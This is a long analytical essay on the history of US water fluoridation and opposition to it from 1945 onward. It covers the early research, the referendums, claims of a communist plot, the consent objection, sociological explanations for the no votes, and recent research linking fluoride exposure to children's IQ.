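# The Fluoridation Panic as a Precedent for Public Fear of New Technology

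## Water fluoridation and the fight against it, 1945 to 1964

Fluoridation means adjusting the fluoride in a public water supply to a level meant to reduce tooth decay. Most drinking water naturally contains a trace of fluoride, the form of the element fluorine found in rock, soil and water. Where there is too little to help teeth, a waterworks adds a compound such as sodium fluoride. American cities aimed for about 1 milligram per litre (mg/L) in the 1940s and 1950s; the federal recommendation has been 0.7 mg/L since 2015. Grand Rapids, Michigan, began the practice in January 1945. The sociologist Allan Mazur (2001), in *Looking Back at Fluoridation*, called it the first technology after World War II to arouse widespread public opposition. Some opponents described it as a communist plot, a claim that a film comedy made famous. The episode has since become a stock example of irrational fear,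 cited by people who think a newer fear, such as fear of AI, is overblown. How good an example it is depends first on what the opponents said and what anyone knew at the time.

Tooth decay starts when bacteria in the mouth feed on sugar and produce acid, which draws minerals out of the enamel, the hard outer layer of the tooth. Saliva puts some of these minerals back between meals. Fluoride at the tooth's surface speeds this repair and leaves behind a mineral that acid dissolves less easily. Dentists of the 1940s and 1950s thought that much of the benefit came from fluoride that children swallowed while their teeth were forming, which the bloodstream carried into the enamel. A 2024 review, *Control of Dental Caries in Children and Adolescents Using Fluoride*, rates the benefit of swallowed fluoride as minor. Fluoridated water also touches the teeth as people drink it, so it can work by either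 route, but the older belief helps explain why health officials preferred treating the water to swabbing children's teeth with fluoride.

### From stained teeth to a target dose

Water fluoridation grew out of research on stained teeth. Frederick McKay, a dentist who opened a practice in Colorado Springs in 1901, found that many of his patients had brown stains on their teeth. In 1909 he and some colleagues examined 2,945 local children and found the stain in 87.5 percent of them, according to the historian Frank Zelko in *Toxic Treatment*. G. V. Black, a dental scientist at Northwestern University who helped McKay, assumed that the mottled enamel would decay more easily. The two men found that it decayed less easily, according to *Revisiting Fluoride in the Twenty-First Century*.

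McKay suspected the water but could find nothing unusual in it. H. V. Churchill, chief chemist of the aluminum company Alcoa, had a commercial reason to investigate, because children in the Alcoa company town of Bauxite, Arkansas, had stained teeth and the company was already fending off charges that its cookware poisoned people. Around 1931 he tested the town's well water with better equipment than McKay had and found the cause, fluoride. Distillations' *Pipe Dreams* (2011) gives the concentration as 13.2 mg/L, while Zelko gives 15.

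H. Trendley Dean, a dentist at the U.S. Public Health Service, then compared towns with different amounts of natural fluoride in their water. Towns with more fluoride had less tooth decay but more staining. Dean concluded that near 1 mg/L, children got most of the protection with staining too faint to matter. In 1942 *Collier's* magazine celebrated Hereford, Texas, as a town without a toothache, but did not mention that its water, with 3 mg/L of fluoride, also stained teeth brown. When a biochemist in Pittsburgh proposed adding fluoride to water that lacked it, Dean objected that nobody had done the long-term studies, and he persuaded his colleagues to run one.

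### Grand Rapids and Muskegon

Grand Rapids would add fluoride to its water while nearby Muskegon, which also drew from Lake Michigan, would not, and dentists would track children's teeth in both cities for fifteen years (Mazur gives the plan as ten). *One in a million*, Michael Lennon's account of the trial, reports that for a baseline they examined all 28,614 Grand Rapids children aged 4 to 16 and all 7,786 in Muskegon. Workers began adding fluoride powder to the water in Grand Rapids on January 25, 1945. City hall had received complaints of sore gums and peeling enamel weeks earlier, because newspapers had announced the wrong starting date.

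A group of Wisconsin dentists wanted towns to start fluoridating before the trial finished. John Frisch of Madison, who was confident enough in fluoride to add it to his own family's water, toured the state urging towns to adopt it at once. He and Frank Bull of the state health board also pressed the Public Health Service to endorse it. The agency at first replied that it would wait for the trial to finish, but it relented in June 1950, little more than five years into the trial. Its chief dental officer wrote that fluoridation "can be encouraged" wherever state and local health authorities and the professions approved, and the Surgeon General confirmed this as official policy before the Senate in April 1951. The American Dental Association and the American Medical Association endorsed fluoridation within about a year.

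The evidence on fluoride's dental effects was already good, but the evidence on its other health effects was thin. Mazur described the latter as crude comparisons of vital statistics between towns with more and less natural fluoride, and medical examinations of children in one trial city after three or four years of exposure. Mazur did not think later studies had borne out the graver health fears, but still judged it reckless by modern standards to promote fluoridation nationally so soon.

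Muskegon, the control city, fluoridated its own water in July 1951 after its officials saw the results in Grand Rapids. At the end of the trial, the researchers could therefore compare Grand Rapids only with its own past, so any other cause of better teeth over those fifteen years would be counted as an effect of fluoride. On that weaker comparison, decay had fallen by 50 to 63 percent among children aged 12 to 14. About one child in ten had some mottling, nearly always hard to see. Other trials provided much of the missing comparison with unfluoridated cities. In New York, Newburgh added fluoride while Kingston, also on the Hudson, stayed unfluoridated for the full ten years. Newburgh's children ended with 58 percent fewer decayed, missing or filled teeth than Kingston's.

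Fluoridation spread quickly after the federal endorsement. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 5,079,321 Americans (3.3 percent of the population) drank water with added fluoride in 1951, and 41,179,694 (22.8 percent) did in 1960. Lennon gives around 50 million for 1960, probably by including people whose water naturally contained enough fluoride. The Public Health Service's *Status of Controlled Fluoridation in the United States, 1945-57* counted 7 million such people, in addition to 33.3 million whose waterworks controlled the fluoride level.

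### Stevens Point and the referendums

No federal agency could order a city to fluoridate, so the fight took place town by town. Opponents won their first public victory in Stevens Point, Wisconsin, one of the stops on Frisch's tour. The city council backed fluoridation in 1949. Alexander Y. Wallace, a local poet and habitual critic of the council, called fluoride a poison in letters and protests until the council dropped the plan in July. Frisch's allies enlisted local women's groups, and in November the council backed the plan again. Wallace then gathered enough signatures to force a referendum in September 1950.

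The council gave Wallace his best argument in May 1950, when it secretly ordered fluoridation to begin four months before the vote. Wallace found out and told the town that outsiders were experimenting on it. He printed handbills with a skull and crossbones and held rallies at which supporters sang "Goodbye, Fluorine" to the tune of "Goodnight, Irene". He also found experts who advised caution, much as Dean had. Frisch's side relied on the science and ignored him. On September 19 the town rejected fluoridation by 3,705 votes to 2,166.

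Other towns followed. La Crosse, Wisconsin, began fluoridating in 1953 and voted it out by a wide margin the next year. The journalist J. C. Furnas reported in *The Fight Over Fluoridation* (1956) that some 250 places had held referendums and a slim majority had voted no. Mazur (2001) found that fluoridation still usually lost when Americans voted on it.

Fluoridation spread anyway, because most places never voted on it. Of the 1,631 communities adding fluoride at the end of 1957, the Public Health Service found that 1,344 had acted through their governing body alone and only 86 through a referendum. Ninety-four communities had stopped at some point since 1945, and 13 of those had started again. The ballot results probably overstate national hostility to fluoridation, since referendums were often held because opponents had organized to get them, as in Stevens Point. They do show that officials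 and voters tended to decide differently on the same proposal. A congressional bill by Representative Roy Wier of Minnesota to outlaw fluoridation at every level of government died in 1954 after hearings.

### Fourteen hours at New York's city hall

New York, the largest city in the country, took twelve years to decide whether to fluoridate its water. Matthew Vaz's *Fluoride in the Water and the Paranoid Style in New York City* tells the story largely through the mayor, Robert F. Wagner Jr., who favored fluoridation but needed the votes of the Board of Estimate, a body of eight that included the five borough presidents. The board had to hold a public hearing first. Nearly 700 people attended it in March 1957, and it ran for fourteen hours while Wagner banged his gavel for order. Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known pediatrician, spoke first, in favor of fluoridation. Thirty-four speakers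 supported the plan and fifty-four opposed it.

Many of the fifty-four talked about tyranny and the end of the American way of life. The objection Vaz finds most compelling came from Arthur C. Ford, the city commissioner in charge of the water supply. Ford said that with more than 5,000 miles of pipes and tunnels, he could not guarantee an even dose, and some faucets would deliver more fluoride than others. The borough presidents of the Bronx, Queens and Brooklyn sided with the opposition, and the Staten Island president said he was completely confused. The board preferred to do nothing in an election year.

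Wagner moved Ford to a lifetime post on a planning board and appointed a successor, who studied the question for two years and reported that the water system could handle fluoridation. A second hearing, in November 1963, lasted twenty hours without a break, after which the board approved fluoridation unanimously. Wagner refused the opponents' demand for a referendum. Fluoride entered the city's water in October 1965.

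### Plot, safety and consent

Opponents made three different claims, sometimes in the same leaflet. The plot claim is that fluoridation was a deliberate scheme, usually communist, to harm or control Americans. The safety claim is that fluoride harms health at the level added to water. The consent objection is that fluoridation medicates people who have not agreed to it, an objection that would apply even if the water were perfectly safe. A person can hold any one of these and reject the others, and evidence that refutes one may not affect the rest. For example, a toxicologist can test the safety claim but cannot determine who should decide what goes into the water.

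As early as March 1952, the Massachusetts Women's Political Club unanimously endorsed a statement that fluoridation was part of a plot by subversives to take over the government, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Women's Club Attacks Fluoridation As Dangerous Plot by Subversives*. The article also summarized the argument of E. H. Bronner, a Los Angeles chemist, that subversives could use the fluoridation equipment to release a deadly quantity at a chosen hour. James Shaw of the Harvard Dental School replied that a harmful dose would be 200 to 300 times what the city proposed, and that a saboteur would find it easier to drop cyanide in the reservoir.

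In May 1955 the Keep America Committee, an anticommunist group also based in Los Angeles, issued a flyer that listed fluoridated water, the polio vaccine and "mental hygiene" as threats to the nation. It described mental hygiene as a plan to turn a free people into zombies. A poster from La Crosse asked parents whether they wanted their children to grow up "as slaves to Russia", a line that the University of Wisconsin-Eau Claire's *Distrust, Conspiracy, & Shifting Views on Public Health* reproduces. In Bronner's version of the plot, the plotters meant to kill, while in others they meant to make Americans docile. Furnas met people who blamed both communists and big business, specifically the sugar industry and Alcoa, which had fluoride to sell. He also passed on a dentist's report that communists in Germany were denouncing fluoridation as something American capitalists had forced on Europe.

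The John Birch Society, the anticommunist organization that later readers most often connect with the claim, came late to it. Robert Welch founded the society in 1958, six years after the Massachusetts resolution. The society endorsed the analysis of Dan Smoot, a right-wing newsletter writer who had asked in February 1959 how rulers could drug a whole population and had pointed to the water supply. Smoot thought well-meaning citizens were laying the groundwork for someone worse, and he did not accuse communists. Other writers dropped such qualifications, and by 1960 the paper *The Independent* was telling its readers that communists knew fluoridation as a method of "Red Warfare".

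Nobody seems to have counted how many opponents believed any of this, but the accounts agree that they were a minority. Distillations describes most opponents as people who saw government overreach and wanted to stop it by democratic means. Furnas, who favored fluoridation and had little patience with its critics, put the "chronic hatemongers" at the bottom of the movement and thought they were fewer than the rest. A February 1955 Scientific American article treated the opposition as a symptom of national irrationality, but did not list a communist plot among the opposition's main themes. Those themes were that fluoridation was an unproven experiment, that fluoride was a poison, and that public treatment of water was socialized medicine and an invasion of individual rights.

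The popular safety objection was that fluoride was "rat poison". Sodium fluoride does kill rats, but the standard reply was that many medicines would too at a high enough dose. Furnas wrote that a person would have to drink several bathtubfuls of fluoridated water at a sitting to get a massive, harmful dose. This addressed the fear of sudden poisoning, but not the concerns of a few well-qualified doubters who asked about small amounts over a lifetime. Clive McCay, a nutrition scientist at Cornell, told a radio audience that the evidence had not ruled out cumulative injury after long use. Alton Ochsner, a prominent New Orleans surgeon, worried that fluoride might damage adults' gums. Both accepted that fluoride prevented tooth decay, but would have been less worried if children stopped taking it once their teeth had matured.

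The best reply to them came from Texas. In 1943 and 1953, federal researchers examined long-term residents of Bartlett, whose water naturally contained 8 mg/L of fluoride, and compared them with people in nearby Cameron, where the level was 0.4 mg/L. Lennon reports that they found mottled teeth and, in some people, bone changes that were visible on X-rays but caused no symptoms. They found no other effect of clinical importance. This was reassuring because Bartlett's fluoride level was eight times the one cities were adding. But the study covered only two small towns, and its examinations covered bones, blood and urine but not children's intelligence, which has been the main subject of the safety dispute since 2024.

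The objection that fluoridation violated consent did not depend on evidence of harm. Furnas quoted an intelligent friend who allowed that fluoride might be good for children and might do him no harm, but who resented a bureaucrat forcing it down his throat. At the 1957 hearing in New York, opponents called it "compulsory mass medication". When supporters replied that cities already put chlorine in the water, opponents could answer that chlorine makes the water safe to drink, while fluoride is meant to change the person who drinks it. Dean told Congress in 1954 that fluoridation was not a treatment because it only prevented decay and cured nothing. Furnas compared it to the vitamin D in milk and said that anyone who disliked it could buy bottled water, though he conceded later in the same article that bottled water cost too much for many families.

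A congressional hearing in 1952 showed that the consent objection could remain even when people agreed on the facts. Dean assured the committee's counsel, Vincent Kleinfeld, that at 1 mg/L no child in Washington would suffer objectionable mottling. Kleinfeld asked, "Who decides what is objectionable, doctor?"

### General Ripper

Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* opened in January 1964, a few weeks after New York's board had voted. In it, an Air Force general named Jack D. Ripper sends nuclear bombers to attack the Soviet Union on his own authority. He justifies the attack by calling fluoridation a "monstrously conceived" communist plot against Americans' "precious bodily fluids".

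Much of the speech has real sources. The story of a communist plot had been circulating for at least twelve years. Ripper drinks only distilled water, rainwater and grain alcohol, and witnesses against fluoridation had brought jugs of untreated water from home to a House hearing in 1954. He warns of plans to fluoridate milk and sugar. Such plans existed, and McCay and Ochsner were among those recommending them, because they wanted to treat children without treating everyone else. Ripper also complains that the substance enters the body without the individual's knowledge or choice. This repeats the consent objection almost word for word, but he offers it as proof of how communists work.

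Kubrick and his co-writers added the origin of Ripper's theory and his response to fluoridation. Ripper forms the theory after blaming the communists for the fatigue he felt after sex, and he responds by starting a nuclear war. Wallace had used a petition, and opponents in New York had used a hearing and a lawsuit.

Opponents of fluoridation were being ridiculed before the film. When Florence Birmingham told the Cambridge city council in May 1952 that fluoride was a communist device for weakening minds and that it also caused breast cancer, The Harvard Crimson's *The Water Cure* mocked her for saving the free world at the expense of children's teeth. Some opponents saw that such claims could hurt their cause. Frederick Exner, a Seattle radiologist and one of the best-known campaigners against fluoridation, told a conference in the early 1960s that talk of a communist plot let the promoters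 ridicule the whole movement, and he called the people who engaged in it the other side's fifth column.

Kubrick gave the joke a national audience in the same year that the historian Richard Hofstadter described fluoridation as catnip for cranks. Mazur calls Ripper the emblem of an exaggerated stereotype of opponents as kooks or right-wing fanatics. He says few neutral commentators took the opponents' arguments seriously because supporters had succeeded in painting them as irrational extremists. The film's effect on that image is hard to separate from the effect of the earlier campaigning. In 1967 another comedy, *In Like Flint*, used a character's fear of fluoridation as a sign that he was insane.

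## Two readings of the opposition: irrational fear, or a dispute over consent and evidence

Richard Hofstadter gave the charge of irrationality its best-known theory. In a lecture at Oxford in November 1963, he described the "paranoid style", his name for political argument that explains events by a vast hostile conspiracy. *The Paranoid Style in American Politics* (1964), an abridgement for Harper's Magazine, traces the style from New England clergymen who feared the Bavarian Illuminati in 1798 to Senator Joseph McCarthy and the founder of the John Birch Society. It leaves out his remarks on fluoridation, which are in the full essay, published in *The Paranoid Style in American Politics and Other Essays* (1965).

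Hofstadter borrowed the word "paranoid" from psychiatry but was not diagnosing anyone. A clinical paranoiac believes the plot is against him, while Hofstadter's paranoid spokesman believes it is against his country. Hofstadter thought such people usually began with something defensible. The anti-Masons of the 1820s and 1830s had some reason to worry about a secret society of influential men sworn to help each other, but the man who wrote their standard work called Freemasonry "Hell's master piece". Claims of a fluoridation plot followed the same pattern. Officials really were putting a chemical into everyone's water on the advice of experts, and some opponents concluded that this was communist subversion. The theory also helps explain why the Keep America Committee's flyer put fluoride beside the polio vaccine and mental hygiene. The three have little in common, but a person who already believed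 in the enemy could blame him for all of them.

Hofstadter did not take the 313 footnotes in McCarthy's 96-page pamphlet as proof of an open mind. In *When public action undermines public health*, Jason Armfield makes a related complaint about later opponents of fluoridation. He quotes Glen Walker, chairman of an Australian campaign group, who objected that no study had proved fluoridation "perfectly safe for humans in all public circumstances". No study could prove that of anything, so a person who held to Walker's standard would never have to change his mind.

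### What Hofstadter conceded

Hofstadter separated the style of an argument from its truth, using fluoridation as one example. After calling the anti-fluoridation movement catnip for cranks, he allowed that scientists might some day find "conclusive evidence that this practice is, on balance, harmful". That would prove the opponents "quite right on the substance of their position", but he thought it could hardly vindicate those who had called fluoridation a way to advance socialism, or to rot people's brains until they gave in to communism. The Harper's version included his theory but omitted this concession.

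The discovery Hofstadter imagined, that fluoridation is harmful on balance, would establish the opponents' claim that it is unsafe. It would not support the claim of a plot, because harm does not show intent, and it would not affect the objection about consent. Because Hofstadter specified harm "on balance," the harm would have to outweigh the benefit to teeth. Evidence of some risk to some people, or of harm at much higher doses, would not be enough.

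He was too generous in one respect. Someone who had called fluoride rat poison would turn out to have reached the right conclusion for a bad reason. People like the nutrition scientist Clive McCay, who had asked about the effects of small amounts over many years, would deserve more of the credit. McCay's question would have been sensible even if later research had found no harm from fluoride.

Hofstadter's theory also leaves most of the votes against fluoridation unexplained. He guessed that the paranoid mentality affected "a modest minority of the population". Chadwick, Lamia and Zaro-Moore, who reviewed the research on fluoridation campaigns for the CDC, report that fluoridation lost 59 percent of 1,009 referendums between 1950 and 1967. A modest minority cannot produce majorities in some 600 elections, and social scientists spent much of the 1950s and 1960s trying to learn why the other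 opponents voted no.

### Explaining the no votes

Bernard and Judith Mausner's *A Study of the Anti-Scientific Attitude* (Scientific American, 1955) found that a smaller share of opponents than supporters in Northampton, Massachusetts, had finished high school. William Gamson later found that people with the most and the least schooling favored fluoridation, while those in between were more opposed.

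By then the most popular explanation was alienation. On this theory, people who felt powerless saw fluoridation as one more thing that experts and officials were doing to them, and voted against it in retaliation. Morris Davis found support for the theory in the opponents' literature, Arnold Green in interviews with their leaders, and Gamson and Arnold Simmel in attitude surveys. The sociologist Brian Martin reviewed this work in *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy* (1989) and thought it weak. The surveys were small, and their questions measured alienation poorly. The pamphlets and interviews were evidence about leaders, who were unlikely to be typical of the people who voted with them.

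Most researchers gave up on alienation as an explanation for a different reason. Polls before a campaign often showed a large majority in favor of fluoridation, but after the campaign the same town would vote no. Chadwick and colleagues explain that a fairly fixed trait like alienation could not easily account for such a quick change. Distrust could still have played a part, since distrustful people learn from a campaign who is behind fluoridation. Gamson later proposed a similar idea, that people are easiest to mobilize when they distrust the government but feel able to influence it. Tests of that idea have had mixed results.

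Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist at MIT, attributed the opposition to confusion instead. In a 1968 article in Science, he argued that fluoridation campaigns exposed voters to people with titles on both sides. Most voters could not tell how much more weight the American Dental Association deserved than, say, the American Academy of Nutrition. They saw experts disagreeing about a possible danger and chose what looked like the safe option. Sapolsky concluded that direct votes were a poor way to make such decisions.

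His account fits the swing in opinion better than alienation does, but it does not explain why some opposition campaigns succeeded in raising doubts and others failed. In a later model, the difference depends on local leaders. When the dispute became bitter, mayors and civic groups that had backed fluoridation went quiet, and voters took their silence as a sign that the proposal had lost its standing.

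The largest study, by Robert Crain, Elihu Katz and Donald Rosenthal, examined how more than 700 cities had handled fluoridation. Stable blue-collar cities adopted it most readily. Middle-class cities had more trouble, because their citizens were easier to organize and their governments made it easier to force a referendum. This fits poorly with the alienation theory, since fluoridation did badly in places where ordinary people had plenty of access to local politics. It does not show that educated individuals opposed fluoridation, because city-level data don't identify who voted no. Surveys of individuals generally found that support rose with education.

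Some places did fit the alienation theory better. The Harvard Crimson's *Fluoridation* (1963) described a campaign in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which the university and the better-off neighborhoods supported fluoridation and the poorer middle and east of the city opposed it. Other divisions had a more ordinary explanation. People over 60 were more likely to oppose fluoridation and parents of young children were more likely to support it, roughly as one would expect if voters saw it as a benefit for children.

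### The case for a real dispute

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg favored fluoridation and thought any hazard unlikely, but in his Washington Post column *Public Finds Conflicts in Fluoridation Vote* (1969), he rejected alienation and confusion as explanations for the opposition. He argued that many voters knew they could not judge the chemistry and were answering a political question that they could judge. They hesitated to force fluoride on neighbors who objected, even for far-fetched reasons, when anyone who wanted it could get it at moderate cost.

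Lederberg also proposed that waterworks add fluoride only in alternate weeks, on a published schedule, so that objectors could store water from the other weeks. He expected very few people to bother.

Like Lederberg, Quimby and Bennett (1972) took the opposition seriously without disputing fluoride's safety. In *Fluoridation*, a study for Congress, they called the strictly medical controversy "no contest" and found the evidence for safety almost compelling. The remaining dispute was about religious freedom, individual rights and who decides in matters of health.

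Martin thought the evidence left room for reasonable doubt. His main complaint was that social scientists had assumed fluoridation was right and then looked for what was wrong with its opponents. His best example is a 1977 survey of people who had signed a petition against fluoridation in Massachusetts. Rochele Arcus-Ting and her colleagues asked them whether they agreed with twelve statements. Signers who turned out to favor fluoridation did better on all twelve, and the researchers concluded that opponents were misinformed. But one of the statements was that the long-term effects of fluoride had not been thoroughly tested, and the researchers scored agreement as wrong. Martin objected that they had treated a disputed position as a fact. He is right about that item, but he discusses only two of the twelve, so his objection does not refute the whole result.

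He also pointed to Europe, where most governments, with Ireland the main exception, had declined to fluoridate or had abandoned early programs, usually without a referendum. Denmark's environment minister cited unanswered questions about health and the environment. These officials had heard from experts, so neither alienation nor a confusing ballot campaign can explain their decisions. Their decisions show that a government could reject fluoridation without believing in a plot, though voters in Wisconsin may not have shared the Danish minister's reasons.

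Martin studied how each side won support for its claims without asking which claims were true. This helped him notice assumptions that other sociologists had missed, but it gave him no way to separate a well-founded doubt from a poor one. He conceded that the major dental and medical authorities all favored fluoridation, and that many opponents were no doubt irrational, alienated or confused.

### Doctors and dentists who hesitated

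Some of the earliest caution came from the American Dental Association, whose Council on Dental Therapeutics warned of possible harm from fluorides in 1944 and 1945, according to *Private Interests and the Start of Fluoride-Supplemented High-Carbohydrate Nutritional Guidelines*. In 1947 the council reversed its position on fluoride that dentists apply to the teeth, and one member, the future association president Harry Lyons, called the change bad policy. Those treatments use far stronger doses than tap water, so the dispute is not evidence that the council opposed fluoridation. It does show that worrying about fluoride's toxicity was a respectable position in the 1940s.

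In 1952 Maury Massler, a professor of children's dentistry at the University of Illinois, warned that water fluoride levels considered safe for most people "may not be safe for malnourished infants and children", because their bodies handle calcium abnormally. Bette Hileman reported in Chemical & Engineering News, in an article that Second Look reproduces, that no study had focused on such children. She also listed pregnant women and people with chronic kidney disease among the groups nobody had investigated when the Public Health Service endorsed fluoridation.

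Supporters could later answer some of these doubts. By 1972 Quimby and Bennett could cite comparisons that showed no significant difference in death rates from cancer, heart disease and kidney disease between areas with and without fluoride. They also cited autopsies of 728 long-term residents of Colorado Springs, where the water naturally contained 2.5 mg/L of fluoride. This was good evidence against large, common harms in adults, but it did not directly test Massler's worry about badly fed infants.

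Other critics attacked the evidence that fluoridation worked. In a 1960 book, Philip Sutton found serious flaws in the methods of each of the main North American trials. Martin searched a citation index and found no social science study of the controversy that cited the book. The physicians Frederick Exner and George Waldbott, with the writer James Rorty, had published a book of detailed scientific objections in 1957. Supporters dismissed it as biased and extremist.

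The historian Catherine Carstairs, in *Debating Water Fluoridation Before Dr. Strangelove* (2015), explains why the early concerns faded. Evidence for safety and effectiveness accumulated, the opposition passed to people with little standing in science, medicine or dentistry, and dentists badly wanted a magic bullet against decay. The first is a good reason to drop a concern, but the other two have no bearing on whether fluoride is toxic. Carstairs does not oppose fluoridation, and in the University of Guelph's *Fluoride in Water Controversial for Decades, Says Historian* (2024), she argued that it still helps children who lack regular dental care.

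Promoters used the opposition's ties to extremists against it. In 1965 the American Dental Association's journal ran 29 pages of "Comments on the Opponents of Fluoridation", which Martin cites as documentation of the extreme right-wing and fringe groups involved. Campaign guides advised supporters not to debate opponents in public, on the ground that sharing a stage would make the two sides look equally credible. In *Scientific Knowledge in Controversy* (1991), Martin argued that the professions had used their power to suppress opponents. Refusing to debate someone who talks about Red Warfare is reasonable enough, but the same policy also kept critics like Sutton from getting an answer in public.

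Far-right groups opposed fluoridation, but that does not show whether Massler was right about malnourished children. Hofstadter would have agreed that an argument's supporters do not settle its merits, though he thought a distorted style was "a possible signal" of distorted judgment. With fluoridation the signal is weak because, as he wrote himself, the subject attracted people with an obsessive fear of poisoning. Such people would probably have opposed any chemical added to drinking water, whether it was dangerous or harmless. Similarly, Massler's credentials do not make a handbill with a skull and crossbones a good argument.

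### Loud claims and persuasive ones

Even if some scientists had reasonable doubts, those doubts may not have moved many voters. Few people in a town like Stevens Point had probably read Sutton on trial design. Martin answers that campaigners passed the material on. They searched the dental and medical literature for useful quotations and printed them in papers such as National Fluoridation News, so a voter could learn that qualified people disagreed without reading their work.

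If that is how it worked, Martin and Sapolsky were describing the same voter, who hears experts disagree, cannot tell who is right, and votes no. Sapolsky called her confused because he thought the disagreement was only apparent. Martin might have called her cautious, since her family could take fluoride tablets instead. Her caution seems reasonable if she judged by what she could see, even if she overestimated how evenly the experts were divided.

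The risk consultant Peter Sandman offered another explanation of why such voters were easy to alarm. He distinguished a technology's hazard from the outrage it provokes, and scored fluoridation on thirteen factors that affect outrage, for a total of minus seven. It scored lowest on public control over the decision, trust in the authorities and openness about information, all of which depend on how officials behave. The scores are his own judgment rather than a measurement of voters, but they fit what happened in Stevens Point after the council's secret order.

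People's stated reasons are not a perfect guide to their motives either. Arcus-Ting and her colleagues suspected that opposing fluoridation led people to adopt false beliefs at least as often as false beliefs led them to oppose it. Someone who dislikes being told what to drink may later come to believe health scares, and someone frightened of poison may talk about rights because it sounds better. In *From Evidence to Engagement*, a 2026 study of 14 online opponents, 13 objected to medication without consent and 13 cited general health risks. Because nearly everyone gave both reasons, it is impossible to tell from the answers which came first. Committed online opponents may also differ considerably from people who vote once on a local ballot and forget about it.

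The surviving evidence counts against the idea that most no voters believed in a communist plot. Many of them had apparently supported fluoridation a few months earlier, and it is simpler to suppose that the campaign made them doubt its safety than that they converted en masse to Bircher politics. It is much harder to say how many voted on safety and how many on consent. Polls taken before and after a campaign show that opinion changed, but not which argument changed it. To find out, researchers would have needed to interview the same voters both times, ask which arguments they had heard and believed, and then ask whether proof of safety would change their vote. Asking about Lederberg's alternate-weeks plan would also have helped separate the two groups, because a voter who objected only to compulsion could have accepted it, while one who thought fluoride was poisoning the town's children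 could not.

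## Whether later research proved the opponents right

The John Birch Society believes science has vindicated it on fluoride. In *The John Birch Society Is Still Winning Big*, an article for the society's magazine, Dragu (2023) told readers to "notch another one in 'The Birchers Were Right' column". His evidence was a draft report in which the National Toxicology Program (NTP), a federal body that assesses whether substances are toxic, linked fluoride to lower IQ in children.

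Dragu quoted articles from 1958, 1962 and 1968 to show that the magazine's predecessor had given the same warning all along. The 1958 article called fluoridation socialized medicine, pointed out that people could take fluoride tablets instead, and described the dose as "small daily doses of a deadly poison". The 1968 article repeated an allergist's concern that fluoride was causing Down syndrome, which is a separate issue from the IQ findings. None of the quoted passages accuses communists of planning fluoridation. Dragu was defending the objections about safety and consent, although later in his own article he described communism as the militant arm of a "Master Conspiracy".

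Dentists' organizations reject the claim that fluoridated water is harmful. In January 2025 the American Dental Association (2025) and other groups told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that a judge who had ruled against fluoridation had fundamentally misunderstood the science. *Decision in EPA Case*, from the pro-fluoridation campaign I Like My Teeth, gives the main counterargument, that the National Toxicology Program's (NTP) conclusions apply to water with more than twice as much fluoride as American cities add.

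### The federal reviews

Since 1986 the EPA has allowed up to 4 mg/L of fluoride in drinking water, a limit that matters mostly where natural levels are high. In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that this limit was too high. Around that level, roughly one child in ten developed severe fluorosis, which stains and pits the enamel. Most members also thought that drinking such water for a lifetime probably made bones easier to break. Supporters of fluoridation had long been reassured by Bartlett, Texas, where people drank water containing 8 mg/L with little apparent harm, but the committee considered half that concentration unsafe. It did not assess the safety of water at about 1 mg/L. It thought that several Chinese studies reporting lower IQ in high-fluoride areas justified more research.

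In its final review, published in August 2024, the NTP considered 72 studies of fluoride and children's IQ. It rated 19 as high quality, and 18 of those found lower IQ in children with more exposure. ABC News' *Fluoride in drinking water poses enough risk to merit new EPA action* reported that the NTP concluded "with moderate confidence" that higher exposure is associated with lower IQ. The NTP defined higher exposure as the equivalent of drinking water with more than 1.5 mg/L of fluoride. It said there was too little data to tell whether 0.7 mg/L had any effect.

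The NTP thought the evidence was good enough for a conclusion only above 1.5 mg/L. No one had shown that fluoride was harmless below that level. Opponents tend to cite the review as proof that tap water lowers IQ, while supporters tend to cite the cutoff as if it were a safety finding.

In January 2025, Kyla Taylor and other NTP scientists published a meta-analysis in JAMA Pediatrics that statistically pooled results from 74 earlier studies. Children in the more exposed groups scored 0.45 standard deviations lower, or about seven IQ points. In the 13 studies that measured fluoride in each child's or mother's urine, IQ was 1.63 points lower for each additional 1 mg/L, or 1.14 points lower in the better studies alone.

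The pooled results at low doses depended on how researchers had measured exposure. When Taylor and colleagues looked only at groups with less than 1.5 mg/L of fluoride in their water, the association disappeared, but it remained in groups with less than 1.5 mg/L in their urine. Fluoride in urine also comes from tea, food and swallowed toothpaste, so the urine result does not show that fluoridated water is responsible.

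"Fluoride Exposure and Children's IQ Scores" rated 52 of its 74 studies as having a high risk of bias, and 45 of the 74 came from China. In an editorial in the same issue, the dental researcher Steven Levy objected that many studies relied on a single urine sample, which is a poor guide to fluoride intake over months or years. Such random measurement error would usually hide a real effect rather than create a false one. A more serious problem is that villages with a lot of fluoride in their wells may also differ from their neighbors in arsenic exposure, poverty, or other things that affect test scores.

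### Studies at American doses

The best test of whether 0.7 mg/L is harmful is to study people who drank roughly that much. Warren, Rumore and colleagues (2025) studied a nationally representative group of Americans who were in high school in 1980 in *Childhood fluoride exposure and cognition across the life course*. The study covered nearly 27,000 people, according to I Like My Teeth's *Appellate Court Rules in Favor of the EPA in Fluoride Matter*. Those who grew up with recommended levels of fluoride did slightly better on school tests than those who had not, and they did no worse on cognitive tests at about age 60.

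This is reassuring, but Warren and colleagues had to infer exposure from where people went to high school. They had no record of what anyone's mother drank during pregnancy, which is when many researchers think the brain is most vulnerable. Fluoride also probably did not cause the small advantage in test scores. Fluoridated towns may have had better schools or richer families than the statistical adjustments allowed for, and that bias could hide a small harm.

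A study from August 2026 found a possible harm to children from fluoride exposure during pregnancy. Researchers matched the addresses of pregnant women to fluoride readings from public water systems, then compared the readings with the later test scores of the women's 2,514 children (Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center, 2026). They found no association below 0.675 mg/L. Above that level, each additional 0.5 mg/L was associated with a score 3.36 points lower on tests of fluid cognition, which covers problem-solving, memory and attention. They found no association with crystallized cognition, which covers learned knowledge such as vocabulary.

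The 3.36 points are the predicted loss for each 0.5 mg/L of fluoride above the point where the decline starts. Water at 0.7 mg/L is only 0.025 mg/L above that point, so its predicted loss is 3.36 × 0.025 / 0.5, or less than 0.2 points. At 1 mg/L, the level cities were using in the 1950s, the same calculation gives about 2.2 points. If the association is causal, the opponents of the 1950s had more reason to worry than people who drink fluoridated water today.

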